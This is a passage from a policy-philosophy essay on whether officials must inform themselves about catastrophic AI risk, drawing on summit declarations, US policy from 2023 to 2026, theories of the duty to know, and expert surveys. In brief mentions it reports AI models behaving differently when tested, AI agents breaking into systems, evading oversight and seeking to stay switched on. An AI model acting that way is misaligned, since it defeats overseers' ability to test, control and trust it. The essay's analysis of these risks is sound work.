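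The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the remark, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently, and seek impartial scientific evidence. A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson said in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. That is sensible, but von der Leyen said "we expect", which commits the speaker to one scenario.

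A week later, two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), reported in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had more than 200 signatures, and argued that speculation was already costing Europeans money and resources. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and in Ireland data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024. They also cited the nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. Those payments came before the speech, so the remark cannot have caused them, though the same enthusiasm may have motivated both.

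The scientists objected to how von der Leyen had formed her view, so their complaint would stand even if her forecast happened to be right. The forecast may look less foolish now than it did then, and some people who reject talk of extinction think AI has already reached something like general intelligence. But the Commission had its own scientists to consult, and the commercial interests of Altman, Amodei and Huang were obvious.

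Officials also trust sources outside industry too easily. According to Science|Business, the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appears to have relied in a speech on a study claiming that scientists who used AI discovered 44% more materials. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had publicly disowned the study and said it had no confidence in where the data came from. Her staff could have found this with a quick search.

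Neither group of critics wanted officials to pay less attention to claims about AI. Two of the scientists' three requests to von der Leyen were for more careful examination. The letter is a good precedent for criticising a minister who accepts that AI will cause a catastrophe because company heads say so, but it would do little to defend a minister who had refused to read the evidence.

### Whether officials may ignore the subject

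Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and adjunct lecturer at Stanford, comes closest to the bold version of this view. He told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he could not categorically rule out extinction by AI, but he ranked it with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. Unlike biological warfare, he said, it was a "made-up risk" that people had picked up from science fiction. Nobody expects policymakers to study alien landings, so if the comparison holds, they may ignore the extinction claim too.

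Narayanan and Kapoor also use aliens as an example, but draw a different lesson. If they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, nobody would take the number seriously, and people would ask to see their evidence. Under the bold version, officials need not ask for evidence. Kaplan's comparison was also weaker after July 2026 than it would have been in 2023, because by then AI systems had broken into computers and companies were spending billions to develop them, and nothing similar was true of aliens.

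Another sceptical article, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, calls the takeover scenario a terrifying fantasy and argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping to design vaccines. Yet it says independent experts who can monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems should be a priority. A government can hardly set up a body of such experts without learning what they would test for.

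A better defence of ignoring the subject starts from the effort of learning about it. Scheall argues in *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers* that, other things being equal, policymakers pursue whichever goals they already know how to achieve or could most easily learn to achieve. When the public demands something harder, they tend to pursue other goals, perhaps while pretending to meet the demand. He is not writing about AI, but his argument is easy to apply to it. A minister who must report on loss of control, which nobody knows how to prevent, may hold a summit and make a speech, and her staff will have spent weeks on the speech that they could have spent on a law on deepfakes.

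Scheall's argument explains why ministers neglect hard subjects, but it does not show that they are entitled to. It does give good reason to keep the demands on them small and specific. A sceptical minister could ask her officials for a short paper on the evidence, decide that it does not justify more of her time, and say what kind of event would make her reconsider. Kaplan could hardly object to that, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want her to do more.

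## The view that the duty comes from the evidence, whatever governments sign

Suppose the landlord with the faulty wiring had kept the fire inspector out of the building and so never received a letter. After a fire, most people would blame him at least as much as if he had read a letter and ignored it, because he owed his tenants safe wiring before anyone wrote to him. On a fourth view, governments are in the same position with AI. Officials must find out about catastrophic risk because there are signs of a serious danger and officials can examine those signs. Declarations and reports make this duty easier to see, but governments have it whether or not they sign.

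This view applies easily to a state that stays away from summits and nominates nobody, which was a difficult case for the argument from notice. The philosophical arguments for this view come from work on other subjects, mainly testimony and climate change.

### What happens when a society drops the practice

In *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, Simion criticises the foundations of Goldberg's account. As she reads him, the standards for good belief come from what people are entitled to expect of each other when they share information and act together. If two people want to move a sofa, each must be able to count on the other to form reliable beliefs about where it is, or the attempt would make no sense. She asks what this implies for subjects on which people do not share information or act together.

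Simion imagines a society whose members cooperate on most things but have no practice of sharing information about sexual assault. If Goldberg is right, nobody there is entitled to expect others to take victims' testimony seriously, so people who ignore it break no standard of good belief. The result is worse in a society that actively distrusts victims, because people there expect one another to disbelieve them. Simion thinks a society clearly cannot reduce the weight of victims' testimony just by becoming more sexist.

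She does not discuss governments, but a parallel case can be made for them. Suppose a country's chief scientist briefs ministers on the dangers of AI every six months, and newspapers report on the briefings. Voters rely on ministers being briefed, and a minister who skips a briefing should still have known what was in it. A new government then abolishes the briefings and ridicules the subject, and after some years nobody expects a minister to know anything about it. If the expectation came only from the practice, ministers have released themselves from it, even though AI is no more or less dangerous than before.

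Goldberg assumes that an unjust practice cannot produce legitimate expectations. This may deal with the society that distrusts victims, but it does not help where a practice is simply missing. He could reply that people who cooperate on some subjects may expect reliable beliefs on all subjects. Simion answers that expectations vary with the surroundings, since it is reasonable to expect people in Eastern Europe to know a lot about the region's history, but less reasonable to expect this of people in Canada.

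Goldberg could also point out that victims' testimony is highly reliable. Simion replies that reliability is not enough on his account, because a practice must also make cooperation rational, and people can have practical reasons to keep a bad practice. In one of her examples, a demon will extinguish humanity if people stop distrusting victims. More realistically, competing governments might each find it rational to keep quiet about the dangers of AI, for fear that investment would otherwise move to countries that did. If Simion is right, Goldberg would have to accept that this fear could make their silence legitimate.

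A better reply for Goldberg may be that one party cannot end a practice alone. A doctor who announces that she has stopped reading medical journals still owes her patients up-to-date knowledge, because they go on relying on doctors. Similarly, a new government cannot by itself end citizens' reliance on it for protection. This reply seems right for the first few years, but it fails if the public also stops expecting protection, which could happen because officials have persuaded people that there is nothing to worry about.

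Goldberg can then appeal to general moral standards, and Simion notes that he has recently moved that way. She also rejects moral explanations, arguing that people are morally to blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance was already a failure to handle evidence properly. Moral blame would then depend on the standard it was supposed to explain. This is a serious problem for a theory of justified belief, but it matters less to voters, who want to know what a minister owed them. A moral duty to protect people from harm can supply much of that answer.

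Simion also objects that social expectations do not distinguish between two kinds of failure. Greg, a lazy detective, glances round a crime scene, finds nothing and concludes that there is no evidence against the butler. His colleague Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence that the butler is guilty, but he is the butler's friend and does not believe it. Both let their employer down, but only Dave resists evidence that he has.

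A ministry that never looks into AI resembles Greg. No government could be in Dave's position about catastrophe, because the evidence is far from conclusive. A government could be in his position about narrower facts, for example if its own scientists showed that a model behaved differently during testing and ministers kept citing the test results as proof of safety.

### Why states should know more than their citizens

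If the duty does not come from a practice, something else must explain why it falls on officials in particular. In *The Obligation to Know*, the political scientist Steve Vanderheiden (2015) explains it by what states can find out and how much harm their ignorance can do. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint that ethics textbooks ask what to do when you hear a drowning man cry for help, while modern people hear a thousand such cries every day and could not look into them all. Vanderheiden therefore excuses much of individuals' ignorance, unless it is deliberate.

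States have much less excuse for ignorance than private people do. They pay for research, employ scientists in regulatory agencies, and can ask national academies for advice. They also control a whole country's emissions, and Vanderheiden agrees with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher that people should try harder to cure their ignorance when more depends on it. Vanderheiden calls it a kind of category mistake to judge what a state should have known about the climate by what a reasonable private person would have known.

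Scholars of climate ethics usually say that states could no longer plead ignorance after 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. Vanderheiden agrees, but adds that one could argue earlier research should already have been enough. So the duty began in 1990 at the latest.

His argument only partly applies to AI. He says the 1990 report represented scientific consensus and clearly identified human causes of climate change. No AI report contains a comparable finding about loss of control. A state that had read everything by 2026 would know how models behave in tests and why experts disagree, but not whether a catastrophe was coming, and nobody could fairly blame it for not knowing.

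States also cause climate change through their own emissions, whereas most governments do very little to make AI dangerous. The exceptions are the United States and China, which have roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). On Vanderheiden's reasoning, officials in Washington and Beijing must know the most, even if other governments have signed more. Governments with little expertise may still have a duty that they can meet only together. *How We Fail to Know* (Schwenkenbecher, 2022) argues that groups can have duties to know collectively when no member could do the work alone. For example, three small ministries that could not test an advanced model separately might share a laboratory.

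Vanderheiden borrows an example from the economist Talbot Page that makes the duty even stricter. A chemical company that makes a new substance must learn what others have published about it and what its own research could discover, because the company has the expertise and the harm might be irreversible. By the same reasoning, a government with the skill to test AI models would be responsible for knowing what its tests would have shown, even if it never ran them.

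A state that had to study every imaginable disaster with enormous stakes would have to study Kaplan's alien landings. Vanderheiden therefore requires some evidence that the danger is real, as well as high stakes. An official may object that she cannot know whether there is evidence until she has looked. Vanderheiden answers that people must make reasonable efforts to learn facts that might matter before they know whether those facts do matter. Otherwise, "ignorance so profound that it cannot recognize its own existence" would always be an excuse. A first look takes a state little effort. Two or three officials could stop studying alien landings after a month, whereas a month on AI would give them reason to continue.

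### The American record from 2023 to 2026

The United States is a good test of this view because the leading AI companies are American and the US government has withdrawn from much of the international work on AI risks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares two vice presidents' remarks at international summits. In Britain in 2023, Kamala Harris said that the American priority was to "consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", including "threats to humanity as a whole". In Paris in February 2025, JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and that he had come to talk about opportunity instead.

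Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, as reported in Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty*. His warning could be correct even if AI were very dangerous, so it is no reason to think the danger had shrunk since Harris spoke. The first full Safety Report, whose advisory panel included an official from the US Commerce Department, had come out only the month before.

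CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025) described the American statement at the UN Security Council later that year as a sharper break than Paris, where American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance. Bommasani thought President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might endanger the new scientific panel, though the panel published its first report the following July.

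In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new Safety Report, which explains why the country is missing from the list of those that nominated panel members. American officials do not seem to have said why they declined, and the Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked. The officials may have objected to the contents, or the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January. But American officials had commented on earlier drafts, so they can hardly say that they did not know what the Report was about.

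Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation to the summit in Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He argued that basing policy on safety and "speculative risks" discourages competition, protects established companies and isolates developing countries. The point about competition is reasonable, since large companies can afford to follow safety rules more easily than small ones.

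But calling AI risks speculative is a claim about the evidence, and there was already evidence for some of them. An AI agent had finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and criminals could buy ready-made AI tools for attacks on underground markets, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Kratsios could fairly answer that this is crime and nowhere near a catastrophe, but that answer requires officials to distinguish the risks they consider speculative from the ones they accept.

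Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. They point out that the order gives no purpose for this access beyond identifying the model, and that it gives NIST, the government's standards institute, only a consultative role. NIST's AI centre had agreements with five companies to test their models, and it is unclear whether the new process will be connected to that work.

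At a summit in Washington later that month, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement there on the opportunities of AI. In July, at the UN meeting in Geneva where the scientific panel presented its report, White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues.

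In September, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The two governments nonetheless began a dialogue on AI that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*).

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They are also to prevent the models from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work.

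The accord is voluntary, though the signatories acknowledged that its measures might later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that no government body appoints the auditors or sets a common testing method.

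The accord is strong evidence that the American government knows about some of the risks, since the president signed a page that mentions biological threats and AI systems breaking into computers. But the accord leaves the companies and the auditors they hire to assess those risks. An official who relied on it would know that the companies had promised to look for dangers, but not what they had found.

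That autumn, France asked the other G7 members to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), the French minister Anne Le Hénanff said the United States would not join a statement with the other six and had asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. An American official called the proposal vague and expressed concern about bureaucracy.

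Anyone who thinks the duty comes from the evidence should accept that a government may reasonably prefer its own assessment to an international one. They would then ask who is carrying out the American assessment, whether it covers loss of control, and whether the public will see enough of it to judge. The answers would be better evidence of whether officials had met their duty than the government's signature on a statement in Delhi or Geneva.

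### How the summit texts changed

Other governments' statements changed too. At Bletchley they wrote of "catastrophic" harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers named specific possible sources of severe risk, namely help with chemical or biological weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that governments at both summits broadly agreed to address the risks while avoiding binding rules, and it calls the 2025 Paris summit a major shift.

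The Paris declaration called for AI that was inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, so safety became one aim among several. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the meeting was supposed to continue the work on frontier risks begun at Bletchley, but exposed deep divisions instead. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. A government can therefore refuse to sign a text because it wants the text to do more about danger.

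By 2026 the organisers had renamed the event the AI Impact Summit. The 700 sessions in Delhi covered safety alongside subjects such as data protection and the future of work. Mint reports that Kratsios welcomed the new name as a sign that the international discussion had evolved. According to Lawfare, concern about safety also grew in the G7 countries' statements, then gave way again to talk of prosperity.

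The changes in these texts followed changes in who hosted the summits, who governed the United States, and how much governments worried about falling behind. The researchers did not report that the danger had grown until 2024 and then receded, though someone who read only these texts might conclude that it had. Over the same period, the models became better at tasks useful for cyberattacks, and companies strengthened some safeguards against biological misuse. If the duty to know came from such texts, it would have weakened while the reasons for it grew stronger.

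The public may not share governments' priorities. People and organisations sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN meeting in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with building national capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. Poorer countries have good reasons to put capacity first, since they can do little about AI's risks without trained people. But a declaration that governments negotiate among themselves is a doubtful guide to what citizens may require of them.

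### What a withdrawn signature changes

A government that openly leaves a joint process cancels some expectations. While the United States had an official on the Safety Report's panel, other countries could expect it to take part and share what it knew, and Americans could expect their representative to report back, because it had agreed to participate. The duty to protect people from large hazards never depended on that agreement, so leaving does not end it.

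Withdrawal may also weaken the duty in practice. Vanderheiden's argument then faces an objection much like Simion's to Goldberg. Vanderheiden says that states must know more because they can find out more. A government that dismissed its AI scientists could find out less, so it might seem to have a weaker duty to know. The answer must be that capacity means what a state could do with its resources, since a rich country that has closed a laboratory can reopen it. For a poor country that never had a laboratory, lack of capacity is a real excuse.

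When a government stays out of an expert panel, the main loss is often proof that its ministers had access to the findings. If the government nominated someone, a minister's critics can point to the nomination. If it nominated nobody, they have to argue that a careful minister would have learned of the findings anyway. The American case is easier to prove than most because officials read drafts, attended meetings and publicly explained their objections. A government that quietly stops replying to invitations leaves very little evidence.

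### What the documents add

Even if the duty comes from the evidence, reports still help officials, because evidence scattered across papers takes a lot of work to use. Bommasani says that one conference, NeurIPS, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. No minister's staff could read them all, so a report that sorts the research saves them most of the work of a first look.

People have less excuse for not knowing something when it is easier to find out. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, discusses a South African called Samuel who bought potatoes in 1958 without knowing that prison labourers grew them under brutal conditions. Few people knew, and it would be harsh to blame him. In 1959 a widely reported boycott made the facts public. The labourers' treatment was just as bad in 1960 as in 1958, but if Samuel was still ignorant in 1960 he had no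 such excuse, because he only had to read a newspaper to find out.

Pongiglione lists obstacles to becoming well informed: widespread misinformation, a lack of experts to ask, difficulty telling good sources from bad, and low awareness among the people around you. A good report helps an official with all of these, especially if her ministry has no AI specialist. Reports may therefore make more difference to officials in a small country than to those in the United States, who can consult the researchers directly. Pongiglione writes about private citizens, and suggests in a note that uncovering hidden harms might be a job for experts and institutions alone. Officials belong to such an institution, so they cannot wait for a boycott before looking into a possible harm.

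Officials must also make up for the limits of reports. The UN panel's remit is civilian, so a defence minister has to learn about autonomous weapons some other way. The United States has at least started on that subject. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Department of Defense 90 days to update its policy on these weapons.

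## How far AI experts agree about catastrophic risk

All four views depend at some point on what experts agree about. Sceptics say experts disagree too much for officials to have a duty to give the subject special attention, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree. But it is hard to find out how far AI researchers agree. No institution has the job of establishing this, and survey results vary widely depending on whom the organisers ask and how they word the question.

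### Collecting evidence and forming a consensus

Bommasani thinks governments need more from AI researchers than studies. Someone also has to synthesise the evidence, and researchers have to find out what they can agree on, which he calls consensus formation. He defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. He argues that AI has a few ways of synthesising evidence but "no bona fide mechanism" for forming a consensus on AI policy.

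A synthesis only has to describe the evidence accurately. If some studies suggest that a safeguard works and others suggest that it fails, the writers can report both. To form a consensus, the researchers would have to meet, work out why the studies conflict, and look for a claim they can all accept. Bommasani calls the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy. He thinks its writers can report any consensus that exists but should leave forming one to others, because each edition already takes more than a hundred people many months. He also rules out the international summits as a place to form consensus, because he thinks politics has too much influence there.

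He would give the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He wants the process to be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and others can easily join, and credible, meaning that the result rests on evidence and is free of outside pressure. He admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, but believes that conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this. Also, the conference mainly attracts machine learning researchers, who have only part of the expertise needed to answer questions about losing control of AI.

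Bommasani wrote the paper before the United Nations created its scientific panel, whose 40 members report a broad consensus. By his standards, the panel only partly fills the gap. Its members are experts, but the General Assembly appointed them, and other researchers had little chance to take part in the three months before the first report. Bommasani also warns that rival consensus efforts can split a field. By July 2026, the UN panel and the Singapore conference were using the word "consensus" for different things.

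Experts may agree about catastrophic risk without a formal process for declaring it. But without such a process, officials have to infer how far experts agree from reports and surveys.

### How the climate panel writes its reports

Bommasani takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 and which has since produced six major assessments. As he describes it, governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. Those chosen join one of three working groups based on their expertise.

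For the AI reports, governments nominated people who commented on a draft that others had written. A government whose nominee read a draft of the 2026 Report can claim to have been consulted, whereas a government that nominates an IPCC author may have helped choose who wrote the findings.

Both reports go through several rounds of outside review. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, also reviewed the IPCC's whole process at the request of the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair. A similar review would give officials a better idea of how far they can rely on the AI reports.

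The two also treat uncertainty differently. IPCC authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. Where they fail, they use standard terms tied to numerical ranges, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Report that by 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, but they give no probability for any of the three. They also include forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, which are more definite but are not the writers' own agreed judgement.

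IPCC reports also give more information about who dissented than the AI reports do. According to Bommasani, the IPCC may set out alternative interpretations and attaches comments recording the dissent of authors or reviewers. The AI reports describe opposing views in general terms, and the list of contributors does not show who holds which view. The AI writers also rely more on their own judgement about sources than public health bodies, which often score studies with a standard system called GRADE. They may use work that has not been peer-reviewed if they consider it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations.

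Some of these differences arise because AI reports have to be written quickly. The IPCC has taken about five years over each assessment, and even the AI team's yearly reports have been partly out of date when published. If officials insisted on the IPCC's procedures, the reports would be more authoritative but would describe AI systems no longer in use.

The contributors to the 2026 Report include critics. Among them are Narayanan and Kapoor, whose participation does not imply that they accept the section on loss of control, and Thomas Dietterich, a senior adviser who has publicly criticised a well-known survey for encouraging the idea that AI threatens human existence. Their involvement shows that the writers consulted people who were not already alarmed, and that informed critics had a chance to object if the Report misdescribed their views, but it does not show that the writers adopted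 their suggestions.

### What the AI Impacts surveys found

Surveys are the usual substitute for a consensus process, but respondents give their opinions separately and usually don't hear each other's arguments. The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has questioned people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One group was asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. A minority who gave very high probabilities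 raised the mean. Across the different wordings of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

In September 2026, AI Impacts published the next results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on a survey that researchers answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

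On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. When the organisers combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a lower quartile of 1%, so about three quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more.

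The median doubled in about a year, but this does not show that individual researchers became twice as worried. The organisers drew a new list of authors each time, and a median can jump when many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The survey also does not show what respondents think now, because the field moves quickly and they answered a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

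### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. The panel began in 2025 with 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The Institute also surveys superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and members of the public. Narayanan co-wrote the panel's first paper, so sceptics have contributed to this work too.

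In 2026, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains, the Institute asked how likely it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. That would be over 800 million people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the median answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
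| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

When the Institute told people to assume rapid AI progress, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled. Participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, AI-driven escalation to nuclear war, and AI systems that turn against people. One of the less worried participants thought deaths on this scale would most plausibly involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

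These figures are lower than those in the AI Impacts survey, but the two questions cover partly different outcomes. The Institute's question includes a pandemic that kills a billion people, which the AI Impacts question excludes because humanity would recover. Only the AI Impacts question includes a permanent AI takeover in which nobody is killed. The Institute's panel also includes economists and policy specialists, whereas AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning authors.

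### Who answers the questions

People who agree to discuss AI catastrophe are often more worried about it than people who do not. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to come, along with changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys.

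In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Officials can learn from the interviews what some well-placed people believe, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

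The AI Impacts surveys are much better, because the organisers invite everyone on a defined list, but about 85% of those invited in 2023 and about 90% in 2024 did not answer. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the invitation. He acknowledged that the organisers had tried to reduce this bias and had found no sign of it in the questions that people skipped. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared response rates across groups of researchers in the journal version of the paper. Such checks can use only what is known about the people who did not respond, which does not include how worried they were.

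In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. If that were true of the survey, the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would correspond to about 26% of everyone invited, which is still far more than a fringe. Another participant suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying them about $100 each, which would probably give a more trustworthy result than writing to 20,000.

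Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is one missing sceptic. He read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, and he told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. But some worried people are probably missing too. The organisers of the newer survey think it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These gaps may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

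### How the wording changes the answer

Dietterich also objected that asking for a probability of extinction encourages people to treat extinction as a serious prospect. A British survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers avoided this by asking an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named the existential threat, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%), according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

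As Portfolio points out, this does not contradict AI Impacts. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more, day to day, about scams. The same pattern appears in the AI Impacts survey's questions about concern. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% thought this of powerful AI with badly set goals. An official who cites only the 3% or only the 10% median would give the public a false impression.

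The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and elsewhere ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see how others reasoned, and revise their ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 272 participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody did anything new about them. The Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

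Most of this gap comes from what counted as a catastrophe. The Delphi study included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). A series of cyberattacks on banks could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The Delphi figures are good evidence that experts expect expensive or politically damaging failures, but they provide little evidence for or against the catastrophic-risk claim.

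The Delphi participants were also told to imagine business as usual, whereas most forecasts include a guess about how governments will respond. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, their low figures don't justify a minister doing nothing, because the figures partly depend on governments acting.

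AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that its survey is more robust than people think, and that four versions of the extinction question produced similar answers. The 2024 results partly support this, with a mean of 18.3% on the general version and 18.2% across three versions. But those versions all asked for the probability of something close to extinction, and answers differ most when researchers ask a different sort of question.

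### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how worried to be about AI. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two sides then looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

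Neither side moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity through a collapse in population, very low well-being or extinction. So the sceptics mostly doubted that the danger would arrive this century. The study is useful for the reasons people gave, but it can't be used to estimate how common each view is, because the Institute picked only 22 participants and chose them for their disagreement.

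Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their views fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

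Sceptics may be less familiar with the arguments because they already doubted them, since people who find a theory implausible have less reason to learn its vocabulary. Some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, know the arguments very well and still reject them. Field's result gives an official a reason to ask a reassuring adviser which arguments she has considered, but it does not show that the adviser is wrong.

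Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who relied on a single expert would therefore still face much of the uncertainty.

### Where experts broadly agree

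Few experts are willing to say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero, so Hanania, a political commentator, goes too far when he concludes from the AI Impacts figures that "the field can't agree on anything". Three quarters of the respondents to the newer AI Impacts survey put the chance at 1% or more. Superforecasters are trained to distrust dramatic predictions, but their median estimate was 2.4% by the end of the century. The survey figure might have been lower if everyone had responded, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of such probabilities apply to both figures. But an official would be wrong to dismiss the possibility on the grounds that serious researchers reject it.

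Experts also largely agree that the evidence is uneven. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that researchers cannot yet explain, in terms people can understand, how general-purpose AI reaches its outputs, and that no technique gives a quantitative guarantee of safety. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues say that data on the frequency and severity of even well-documented harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, remain limited. Evidence about a loss of control is even more limited, because it consists of experiments, near misses and arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

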